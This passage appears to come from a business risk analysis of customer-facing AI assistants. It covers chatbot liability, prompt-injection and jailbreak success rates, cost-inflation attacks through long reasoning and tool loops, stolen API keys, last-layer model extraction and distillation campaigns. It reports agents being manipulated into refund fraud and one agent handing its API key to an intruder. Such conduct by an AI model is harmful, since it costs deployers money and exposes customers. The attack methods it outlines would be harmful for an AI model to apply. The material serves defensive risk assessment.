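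The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers that sound like policy. Paying one customer costs little, but if 1,000 customers rely on the same wrong answer and each loses C$650, roughly the refund at stake in Moffatt's case, the firm owes C$650,000.

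Liability is less certain when the customer caused the error on purpose. In December 2023 a visitor told the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with everything and to call each answer legally binding. The visitor then offered a dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. The dealer sold no car at that price. Moffatt bought tickets because he believed the chatbot, whereas the visitor in Watsonville knew the offer wasn't serious and would have struggled to persuade a court otherwise.

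Indirect injection could be worse for the deployer in this respect. If an outsider plants false instructions in a product review and the assistant repeats them to an honest shopper, the shopper is in much the same position as Moffatt. The shop might argue that it was also a victim, but it chose to let the assistant read the reviews.

Manipulation harms the victim quickly, often within a single conversation. The deployer may learn of it weeks later, as Meta did, and pay later still. Air Canada received the tribunal's order fifteen months after the chatbot's reply. The common advice that manipulation does immediate harm therefore fits victims better than deployers.

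### How often attacks succeed

Three sets of tests from 2025 and 2026 measured the likelihood of manipulation. Fuel iX, which sells automated security testing and is part of the outsourcing company TELUS Digital, published *State of GenAI safety and security*. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a simulated environment for attacking agents in settings that include customer service.

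| Test | Set-up | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel iX | 24 models as a bank's support chatbot; 750 automated attacks in 15 categories | Any engagement with a forbidden request, even after a refusal | 1.13% to 64.13%, depending on the model |
| He and Zharmagambetov | 13 models using tools, writing code or operating a computer; 464 people made 272,000 attempts | Hidden instructions changed what the agent did | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
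| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | Customer-service agents with refund and store-credit tools; attacks refined to work | The agent went along with financial fraud | 95% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 |

The three rates aren't comparable, mainly because the definitions of success are so different. Fuel iX counted a chatbot as failing if it refused a request but then added related information, which many banks would consider polite. It also tested the models with a system prompt but without the separate filters that a bank might add. The judge was another AI model, whose verdicts Fuel iX estimates may vary by 5–10%. Fuel iX expects these errors to average out across the whole test, but a score as low as 1.13% still isn't reliable to two decimal places.

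The comparison between models is more useful, since all 24 had identical instructions. Attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 3.89% of the time against its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Smaller "mini" models often failed more than 40% of the time, and a deployer might well choose one for a busy support desk because they cost less. Attacks on privacy and personal data worked best, succeeding 33.1% of the time on average.

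Fuel iX also found that attacks which failed at first sometimes succeeded on the third, fifth or tenth attempt, so a low success rate is less reassuring than it looks. In the competition, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need 8 attempts for an even chance of success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 139 against Claude Opus 4.5. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and some targets may resist every version of an attack. But one person can send 139 messages in an afternoon, and a script can send them much faster. A more resistant model gives the deployer more time to notice an attack, but only if someone is checking the failed attempts.

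The 95% figure comes from attacks that researchers had optimised, so it is closer to a worst case than to what a typical dishonest customer would achieve. When researchers stated a malicious goal openly in the same tests, the agents refused every time in five categories, including the disclosure of personal data, bulk deletion and abusive messages. Financial fraud was the only category in which they sometimes complied.

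*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* attributes this to the ambiguity of refunds. A request to delete every customer record looks wrong, but honest and fraudulent refunds use the same tool. The agent can tell them apart only by checking the facts of the order against specific limits in the firm's policy. For the retailer with the broken kettle, this means the assistant's judgement is least reliable when it uses its most useful power, issuing refunds.

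### The case against ranking manipulation first

Most known manipulation has done deployers very little harm. The Chevrolet dealer suffered some ridicule. The Bunq attack and the phishing transcripts were demonstrations that warned the companies involved before any known loss. Prompt injection ranks outside the top ten in OWASP's own records, though the defence effect may be hiding some of the risk. Even the Instagram takeovers, the one case here with thousands of victims, depended on a missing check that ordinary software testing could have caught.

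Manipulating a chatbot that has no tools or private data does little harm. Suppose a retailer's assistant only answers questions from public help pages. A manipulator can make it write something foolish, but the reply appears on the manipulator's own screen. The retailer would probably lose more from an hour's outage in December than from a year of screenshots of such replies.

The objection is right for that retailer, and manipulation shouldn't rank first. The remaining risk is that honest customers will rely on wrong answers, and better source documents will reduce that risk more than any defence against attackers.

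Fewer assistants are now limited to talking. *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026) describes how support automation used to hand a customer to a human agent whenever money or account data was involved, so that the human authorised the change. Firms worried mainly about their reputation, because a chatbot could only say the wrong thing. They are now giving assistants the authority to make these changes. A low incident count from the years when most chatbots could only talk is therefore poor evidence about assistants that can move money.

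David C expects language models to repeat the history of SQL injection. Researchers described that attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. The analogy doesn't prove that the same will happen with language models, and firms can at least restrict an assistant's tools from the first day. But the Instagram case followed the same pattern much faster. Meta announced the new powers in March, and somebody was abusing them by 17 April. A deployer that ranks manipulation low because its chatbot can only answer questions should redo the ranking before it connects the first tool.

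## What harm do outages and runaway bills do?

Someone who can't manipulate an assistant can still make it slow, unreachable or very expensive to run just by using it. Outages are usually short, but runaway bills can grow unnoticed for weeks. The largest documented bills come from stolen API keys rather than from messages typed into a chat window.

Whether a deployer suffers an outage or a runaway bill depends largely on where the model runs. A firm that uses its own machines has fixed computing power, so too much work slows or stops the service. A firm that rents its model can draw on the provider's much larger capacity, and pays for whatever it uses.

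### How a short message becomes a large bill

A language model runs once for every token it writes, so the cost of a request depends heavily on the length of the output, which nobody knows in advance. Reasoning models also write a reasoning trace, the working that comes before the final answer, and providers charge for it even when they hide it from the user. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the cost of a request as a fixed amount per token multiplied by the total number of tokens in the prompt, the reasoning trace and the answer. The sender writes only the prompt, but a short prompt can cause a very long trace.

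The following figures are illustrative. They assume a price of $15 per million output tokens and ignore the cost of input.

| Type of reply | Output tokens | Cost of one | Cost of one a second for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 300 | $0.0045 | $389 |
| Answer after long reasoning | 50,000 | $0.75 | $64,800 |

Both rows involve 86,400 requests, so a limit on the number of requests would affect both equally. If the attacker spreads the requests over 1,000 accounts, each account sends one message about every 17 minutes, less often than many real customers do. OWASP had this kind of asymmetry in mind when it moved unbounded consumption up its list.

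A reply of 50,000 tokens is at the high end. The attack prompts that Liu and colleagues tested on ten models produced 18,759 tokens on average. At the same price, each reply would cost $0.28, and one reply a second would cost about $24,000 a day. Prices vary even more than reply lengths. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-5.5 Pro at $270 per million output tokens, so a 50,000-token reply would cost $13.50, though few firms would use a model that expensive for customer support.

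### Ordinary flooding

In a flood, the attacker sends more requests than the service can process. Suppose a firm's server handles nine requests a minute and an attacker sends ninety. The queue grows by 81 requests a minute. After ten minutes it holds 810, and a new customer will wait an hour and a half.

Liu and colleagues measured a rate of about nine requests a minute for short factual questions on a single server with eight data-centre processors. Their server handled one request at a time, but commercial services process many together, so a real attacker would need far more traffic.

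Floods are the easiest of these attacks to recognise. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes limits on request rates, input length and tokens as generally effective against attackers who send large numbers of requests at once. But a limit can also help the attacker if everyone shares it. If a provider allows the retailer 1,000 requests a minute and bots use 950 of them, only 50 are left for real customers. Most people then can't use the assistant, even though the provider's machines are working normally.

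### Inputs that prolong reasoning

Li and colleagues tested whether an attacker could overload a server with a low rate of requests. They ran a small model on four consumer graphics cards and sent it ten specially constructed prompts a minute, a rate that ordinary limits allow. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes. After eight minutes, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed or timed out. Capping replies at 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. A cap of 128 tokens kept the service stable but is too short for many useful answers.

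Preparing the attack cost between two and 44 cents in the examples Li and colleagues give. But their server was weak, and they didn't try to bring down a commercial service. On commercial models they measured only whether the prompts produced very long output. Prompts built for one model also worked poorly on unrelated ones, so an attacker has to know or guess which model the retailer uses.

In a simulation on the stronger server described above, Liu and colleagues queued 100 short factual questions and replaced some with attack prompts. When 10% of the requests were hostile and replies could run to about 32,000 tokens, the hostile requests took 64.3% of the computing time. The server answered 4.28 legitimate questions a minute instead of 8.52. Replacing the same number of questions with ordinary ones would have reduced legitimate users' throughput by only about a tenth. Even 1% hostile traffic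 took a fifth of the computing time.

Shorter replies did help in this test. With a cap of about 4,000 tokens, the same 10% of hostile requests cut throughput for honest requests by 28.5%. Both experiments probably exaggerate the danger to a large service, where one slow request doesn't hold up everyone behind it, but a firm that runs an open-weight model on one or two machines has reason to take the results seriously.

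An attacker can also plant the extra work in something the assistant reads. Kumar and colleagues hid time-consuming puzzles in web pages and other reference text, then asked nine reasoning models ordinary questions about that text. The models solved the puzzles in their hidden reasoning and then answered the questions, usually about as accurately as before, so a customer would notice at most a longer wait.

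The largest increase was for OpenAI's o1 on a set of short reading questions, where its reasoning rose from about 160 tokens to 7,440, or 46 times as many. On questions about longer web pages, it rose from 570 to 7,150, or 13 times as many. The totals under attack are nearly the same, and the multiples differ because the short questions normally needed so little reasoning. At $15 per million tokens, either attack adds roughly ten cents to a conversation. If a poisoned product page came up in 10,000 of the retailer's chats, the extra cost would be around $1,000, which is annoying but wouldn't put a shop out of business.

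The problem persists in newer models. In the same tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, used 1,710 reasoning tokens under attack, while Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900. But not every attack works in every setting. When Kumar and colleagues tried the *ReasoningBomb* method against o1, its reasoning rose only from about 920 tokens to 1,100. Liu and colleagues designed the *ReasoningBomb* prompts to be the user's whole message, which may be why the prompts did so badly in a test where the model had a different question to answer.

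### Loops of tool calls

An assistant that uses tools calls the model again after each result, and the software usually sends along everything it has gathered so far. The deployer therefore pays for the same text repeatedly. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. If the opening prompt has P tokens, each tool result has T tokens and the assistant calls the model N times, the total input is

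N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2.

If the prompt is 1,000 tokens and each result adds 500, ten calls use 32,500 input tokens and twenty calls use 115,000, about three and a half times as many.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues then tested what an attacker could do by controlling the results of a tool the assistant already used. The results looked plausible but were padded or prompted the assistant to ask for more. The 69 attack sessions with known prices cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive of nine normal sessions.

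The reported amplification of 14,293 times makes the attack sound much worse than it is, because it compares all the input in a session with that session's first call. Even a normal session grows a good deal by that measure. When attack sessions and normal sessions both ran for four turns, the attacks cost at most 1.31 times as much. Most of the damage seems to come from keeping the assistant running, and much less from padding each result.

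Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, went further with a malicious tool that withheld its real result until the assistant had made a series of long, pointless calls. In the worst case, Mistral Large wrote 57,255 tokens for a task that normally took 87, or 658 times as many. Across the six models, the smallest average increase was 65 times. The assistants nearly always finished the job, so a firm that checked only the final answers would have found nothing wrong. The researchers tested the attack in a simulator, not on commercial products.

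At $15 per million tokens, that worst case costs $0.86, close to the average that Zhang, Xia and colleagues found. The cost of one such conversation is trivial, but an attacker who controls a popular tool can raise costs for everyone who uses it. If the retailer's assistant checks a courier's tracking service in 5,000 chats a day, an extra $0.82 per chat adds up to $4,100 a day.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues say they do not address how common the attack is or why someone would attempt it. An attacker who has broken into the courier's systems could instead plant instructions that steal customer data, which is worth more to them than raising the retailer's bill. Faulty tools that keep requesting retries may well cause such loops more often than hostile tools do.

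### Stolen API keys

A thief who has the deployer's API key can bypass the chat window and any limits the deployer built into its chat software. The thief also has a much stronger motive than someone who runs up a retailer's bill through its assistant, which only hurts the retailer. A stolen key gives the thief free access to an expensive model, which they can use themselves, resell or use to collect answers for training a copy.

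METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published an account of such a theft. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a software flaw silently disabled the server's login requirement. An intruder found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key, and got it. The intruder used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, or some $29,000 a day.

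METR had received the credits free from the model's developer, so the $600,000 did not come out of its own money. The free credits were also part of the reason nobody noticed. There was no bill to pay, no natural ceiling on spending and no way to set a limit on that key. METR's staff were used to heavy usage and to odd error messages about rate limits, and some of them couldn't see the requests that had hit those limits on the internal dashboard. A retailer with steady traffic should find a sudden rise easier to spot if someone is monitoring usage.

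Smaller firms have reported bills they could not afford. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* describes a company of three developers in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google services. In two days in February 2026, someone used its API key to run up $82,314 in AI charges, equal to 38 years of its normal spending. The account comes from the developer's own Reddit post.

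A post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), describes a similar case in which a family tyre shop in Brazil faced a $14,000 bill. According to the post, the shop's Google Maps key had gained access to Google's Gemini models without warning. If that is right, a firm can be exposed to such bills through a key that nobody there thinks of as an AI key. Both accounts give only the victim's side, and neither establishes how much the firm finally had to pay.

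Security companies report still larger losses. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, warned that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases. The victims included retailers, banks and transport firms on several continents. Firms tend to call in incident responders after something serious, and Google sells protection against such attacks, so we can infer little about the typical theft from these cases. But the figure is believable, because it is only about three and a half times METR's daily average, and the Mexican startup's bill works out at $41,000 a day.

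These are the only large losses in this section that happened outside a laboratory. A deployer worried about denial of wallet should therefore check where its keys are before it looks at prompts written to run up its bill.

### How long the harm lasts

Customers notice an outage within minutes, and it usually ends soon after the firm blocks the hostile traffic and clears the queue. In the flooding example, the 810 waiting requests would occupy the server for another 90 minutes if nobody deleted them. The attacker can return from new addresses, but the firm can see each attempt and loses little permanently.

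Prompts that prolong reasoning are harder to block because they look like real questions. Liu and colleagues tried two filters together, one on the prompt and one on the start of the output, and caught 1.6% of their own attack prompts. A firm under such an attack might have to shorten everyone's answers until it found the accounts responsible. The service would stay up but be worse for all customers.

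A runaway bill can last much longer than an outage because the service may keep working normally while the bill grows. METR's intruder had three weeks to run up charges. The tyre shop's owner reported the problem within hours, but according to the forum post the billing data took ten hours to appear. At the illustrative rate of $64,800 a day, a ten-hour delay costs $27,000 before any charges are visible. Firms that check their spending only when the monthly invoice arrives could lose far more.

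A hard spending limit caps the loss, but it can also give an attacker an easy way to cause an outage. If the limit is $500 a day and each request costs $0.75, 667 requests use up the day's budget. At one request a second, that takes about eleven minutes, and the assistant is then offline for every customer until the limit resets or someone raises it. Most retailers are still better off with the limit, because they can survive a day without chat more easily than the $64,800 bill for a full day of requests at that rate.

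### When an outage is more than a nuisance

Suppose the retailer's assistant is down for two hours in December and 1,000 customers try to use it. If one in ten would have spent £40, and half of those come back later, the retailer loses £2,000 in sales. Some of the other customers will phone instead, which means longer queues and perhaps overtime. These figures are invented, but a retailer can replace them with its own in a few minutes. Many will find that a short outage costs less than they feared.

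An outage does more harm when the assistant is the customer's only way to reach the firm. If a bank has closed its phone line and its assistant is down, a customer whose card has just been stolen can't block it, and the thief has more time to spend the customer's money. Delay also harms a traveller stranded overnight by a cancelled flight or a patient trying to change an urgent appointment.

Keeping a staffed phone line or a simple web form for urgent requests reduces the harm from an outage more than making the assistant slightly more reliable. This backup needs to work without the assistant's model. If the phone system uses that model to understand callers, both channels will fail together.

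A deployer that rents its model also depends on its provider's uptime. If, for example, the retailer's own systems work 99.9% of the time, the provider's work 99.5% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the assistant works about 99.4% of the time. That leaves roughly 52 hours of downtime a year, about 44 of them caused by the provider. The provider can easily cause more downtime than the retailer's own systems, even if nobody attacks the retailer. The retailer can block an abusive user in its own chat window, but when the provider fails, it can only wait or switch to a second model that it has already tested.

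## How is a model copied through its public interface, and how good is the copy?

An outsider can copy a model using only its answers to their questions, either by working out its weights (model extraction) or by training another model on the answers (distillation). Extraction has so far recovered only a small part of a commercial model's weights. Distillation recovers none, but companies have caught rivals using it on a large scale, and recent tests suggest that a model trained this way can learn a great deal from the original.

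### Extracting one layer

In the best-known extraction, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). OpenAI gave permission beforehand and confirmed that the method had worked.

The method depends on the last layer of a language model producing more numbers than it takes in. The model first turns a prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer then converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, the last layer computes 32,000 scores, one per token, from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

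A toy model shows how output scores can reveal the size of a model's hidden state. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the vocabulary has three tokens, with scores *a*, *b* and *a + b*. The third score equals the sum of the other two for every prompt. Someone who saw only the scores would soon notice this and conclude that the model computes all three from two hidden numbers.

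The same rule applies to real models. The scores are the product W × g, where g is the hidden state and W is the table of weights in the last layer. If g has *h* numbers, the score lists from any set of prompts contain at most *h* independent patterns. The attacker gathers more than *h* lists and counts the independent patterns to estimate *h*.

On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the count rose with each new prompt until it levelled off at about 2,048. Carlini and colleagues tried the method on six open models, and for five of them its result was within one of the correct size. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

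The same calculation also yields the weights of the last layer, though not exactly. In the toy model, the two hidden numbers could instead be *a + b* and *a − b*, with different weights that produce identical scores. The attacker can't tell which version the model uses, so they get only an equivalent of the layer.

Commercial APIs never showed customers the full list of token scores. But some showed the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, and customers could combine these features to work out the remaining scores. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, Carlini and colleagues measured the size of the hidden state for under $200 and estimated that recovering the whole last layer would cost under $2,000. They warned the affected providers, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

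A thief who steals only the last layer does not have a working copy of the model. That layer has about 131 million weights in LLaMA 7B, roughly 2% of the model, and about 0.4% of the weights in LLaMA 65B. The thief still lacks the rest of the model, which produces the hidden state that the last layer needs as input. The thief does learn the model's width, which hints at its total size.

Researchers had earlier reconstructed some small neural networks almost completely by changing the input very slightly and watching the output. This method doesn't work on language models, because their input is made of whole tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. Commercial models are also much larger and contain components that the earlier methods can't handle. Carlini and colleagues worried that someone might extend their attack to more of the model, but a rival who wants the model's abilities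 has an easier option.

### How distillation works

In distillation, researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student.

The copier first chooses which tasks to cover, because a student model learns mainly what its training examples contain. A rival of the retailer would ask about returns, late deliveries and faulty goods, and could ignore unrelated subjects such as chemistry. The campaigns that Anthropic uncovered similarly concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use.

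The copier then sends the tasks to the teacher and stores its answers or other output. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek also had Claude grade work against a rubric, which would let Claude's grades guide the training of another model. Other distillers have the teacher write new tasks for training the student.

Some of the training material will be bad, and the student model will learn any mistakes in it. Filtering out bad examples is easy for code, because the copier can run each program and discard those that fail. It is harder for customer support, where two replies can both be correct but only one calms the customer.

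During training, the student model predicts the teacher's answer to each task one token at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely. A retailer might fine-tune a model on its own support conversations in the same way. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and the software rewards successful attempts.

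Finally, the copier tests the student on tasks that were not in the training set. A student that has only memorised answers will fail them. The results also show which skills are still weak, so the copier can get more examples of those from the teacher.

Researchers distinguish between a copy that performs as well as the original in some area and a duplicate that gives the same output as the original for every input. The student model is not a duplicate, but distillation is meant to produce the first kind of copy, which is usually all a competitor needs.

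### Why the early copies disappointed

Early attempts suggested that distillation copied a model's style much better than its abilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested open models trained on ChatGPT's answers, with up to 13 billion parameters (weights) and training sets of up to 150 million tokens. These models picked up ChatGPT's style and became better at following instructions, but they fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses, presumably because a fluent, well-organised answer looks right to anyone who doesn't check it.

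The paper concluded that a company with one of the best models could protect its lead by pre-training a better base model than its rivals. Most of a model's ability comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text, and a few million tokens copied from a stronger model can't make up for a weak base model.

The same argument is much less reassuring for a retailer. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* says that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily mimic the persona and behaviour of the other's model. A retailer that has fine-tuned an open-weight model is in this position, because its competitor can download the same base model. The retailer's fine-tuning mostly added tone, persona and adherence to house rules, which were the easiest things to copy even in 2023.

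A student model trained on the assistant's replies would sound like the retailer's assistant, but it still could not look up orders, check stock or issue refunds, because those functions depend on the retailer's other systems.

People who copy frontier models now start with far stronger student models than in 2023 and train them on much larger collections of answers. If the exchanges that Anthropic counted averaged 2,000 tokens each, they totaled 32 billion tokens, over 200 times the largest training set in the 2023 experiments. Distillers have also started to collect something that ChatGPT did not offer in 2023.

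### What reasoning traces add

Distillers now also try to extract a model's full reasoning traces, of which customers typically see at most a summary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls these traces a prime target in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

A reasoning trace is more useful to a student model than the answer alone. Suppose a customer returns a £30 kettle bought with a voucher, and the assistant refunds £24. A student trained only on the answer might learn to deduct either £6 or 20%, which would give a refund of £44 or £40 on a £50 toaster. If the trace includes "the voucher took 20% off, so refund what the customer paid", the student is much more likely to learn the right rule. Without the trace, it would need more examples to tell the rules apart.

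Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of this effect. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults from open-source software projects. A student model trained on full reasoning traces reportedly fixed 402 of them (80.4%), against 359 (71.8%) for one trained on summarised traces. A repair counts if it passes the project's own tests.

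A gap of 43 faults is too large to explain by chance in the choice of questions, which would typically move the difference by about 13. But training the same student twice can also give different scores, and the calculation doesn't cover that.

The gap between 80.4% with full traces and 71.8% with summaries measures how much was lost by training on summaries. The two scores alone can't settle how good a copy distillation produces, because how much each student learned depends on its score before training. With a hypothetical starting score of 70%, training on summaries added less than two points and training on full traces added about ten, so hiding the traces would look like a strong defence. If the students started at 40% instead, summaries alone produced nearly four-fifths of the gain from full traces, and hiding the traces would look like a weak defence.

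The comparison may also reflect how much text each student was trained on, since a full trace is much longer than its summary. The reason for the difference wouldn't matter to someone copying the model, but it matters to a provider deciding what to hide.

OpenAI found the same pattern in coding and defensive security tasks, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). Student models given exact reasoning traces outperformed those given high-level summaries, and the advantage remained after a light round of reinforcement learning.

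Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that most tests of distillation defenses stop too early, because a real attacker would continue training the student model after distillation. When they continued the training, students that had learned from data easily obtainable through current APIs improved as much at reasoning as students that had learned from full hidden reasoning traces. They conclude that hiding the exact trace probably achieves little if outsiders can still reconstruct an approximate one.

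The two findings are compatible. OpenAI compared exact traces with high-level summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues compared exact traces with data good enough to rebuild rough ones. The tasks and the amount of reinforcement learning also differed. It seems likely that a good set of traces gives the student a head start and that further training, with more computing power, can make up much of the difference. If so, a copier with plenty of computing power would need the hidden reasoning less than a copier without it.

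Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial reason to show that their hidden traces are valuable, since customers dislike losing them. O'Shei objects that users pay for those tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process is going wrong. This commercial interest makes the contrary result from outside the two companies more important, though it isn't grounds for dismissing the experiments.

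These students did not need to match their teachers to be useful. A student that fixes 359 out of 500 software faults does much more than imitate a style, regardless of what it could do before training. The 2023 finding still holds for a weak student trained on a modest set of answers, but it is out of date as a claim about distillation in general.

### The campaigns that companies and governments have disclosed

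The first detailed disclosure came in February 2026, when Anthropic divided its 16 million exchanges among three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and politically safe answers to sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use and vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
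| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1%. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An honest customer might do the same, so the switch is weaker evidence of copying than the request data.

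Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services, but outsiders can't check the records. The total also depends on a judgement about intent. Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee describes these as interactions that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. A single request for a careful data analysis looks the same whether it comes from an analyst or a distiller, and only repetition across hundreds of coordinated accounts distinguishes the two.

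The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that in the same month, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. In September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract protected reasoning that had started by the first week of July. It called the activity "consistent with" distillation, a careful phrase because a provider can see someone collecting reasoning but usually can't see what they do with it afterwards.

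The US government has gone further than either company. A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, blamed deliberate, industrial-scale activity on foreign entities "principally based in China". In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had identified. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, which they describe as the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement.

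The advisory's account of DeepSeek's distillation contains an error. It states that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and it dates R1 to early 2025. But two of the twelve came out after that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek can't have used either to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek published during 2025, but the two models would still be too late for the distillation period the advisory gives.

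The list of models that Moonshot AI distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. This is odd because Moonshot wouldn't have needed to get past any access controls to use it.

These mistakes weaken the advisory's account of which model trained which. They do less to weaken the claim that large campaigns took place, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already made from their own records. But the agencies may have relied partly on information from the same companies, so the three disclosures may not be independent evidence. The scale of the collection also doesn't prove that distillation was the "core" of anyone's strategy. To show that, the agencies would need to know how good the Chinese models would have been without it.

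DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying base model had been exposed to web pages containing text from OpenAI's models, as most recent models have. This reply predates the 2026 disclosures and doesn't address Claude.

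Some critics accept that the copying happened but dispute how unusual it is. *The distillation panic*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, calls distillation an industry-standard technique and its use through closed APIs a long-standing grey area. Nvidia, for instance, distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk began by saying that AI companies generally distil.

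That argument is more about blame than risk. Toner explains that the American companies consider the campaigns a breach of contract because their terms forbid using the service to train competing models. If the practice is as common as Interconnects suggests, a provider should expect more copiers than the six named in the advisory, including some in its own country.

### What a campaign costs

Collecting the answers is cheap compared with building a frontier model. Take 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at the illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens:

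16,000,000 × 2,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480,000.

Each answer costs three cents. On the same assumptions, MiniMax's share would have cost $390,000, Moonshot's $102,000 and DeepSeek's only $4,500.

The real bills could have been much higher or lower than this estimate. If each answer also used 8,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the total would be $2.4 million. The estimate also leaves out input charges, which can be high for coding agents. But NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, and a flat monthly fee can make each answer far cheaper than the API price.

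Getting access adds to the cost of copying when the provider refuses to sell. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the copiers went through resellers. Anthropic says one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The copier must then pay for computers and staff to train the student model, and will throw away some of the answers it bought.

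DeepSeek gave the training cost of V3 as $5.6 million, which NSA, CISA and FBI call misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. If that cost means API fees, even the full $480,000 in fees would raise the figure by less than 9%. If it means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without a teacher model, the omission could be far larger, and nobody outside the company can say how large.

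A retailer's assistant would be even cheaper to copy because it does much less. Suppose a competitor wants 20,000 replies of 300 tokens each to teach its own model the assistant's manner and house rules. At the same price, those replies would cost $90, and the retailer would pay for them if the competitor collected them through the public chat window.

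## What does the owner lose when a model is copied, and when?

The simplest argument for ranking theft low is that the owner still has the model and customers notice nothing. The day after a competitor copies the retailer's assistant, the assistant works exactly as it did before and customers still get their refunds. The only trace may be $90 on the bill.

The owner loses exclusivity, meaning the chance to charge for something nobody else offers, only once the copy reaches the market. That loss is small for the retailer, which makes its money from selling kettles, and larger for a provider that sells the model itself.

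Prices suggest how much a provider could lose. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot AI priced its new model at $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, scored Kimi at 55 and Opus at 58. A customer who buys a billion output tokens a month would save $10,000 each month by switching. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, but it can't attribute every lost customer to copying. OpenAI sells GPT-6.1 Sol at the same price as Kimi, so Anthropic would face cheaper competition anyway.

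### Why copy a model when good ones are free?

An attacker with the skill and resources to replicate a model would probably find it easier to download an open one and customise it. Hector made this argument in *Mapping attacks on generative AI to business impact*, written for IBM when firms were only starting to adopt generative AI.

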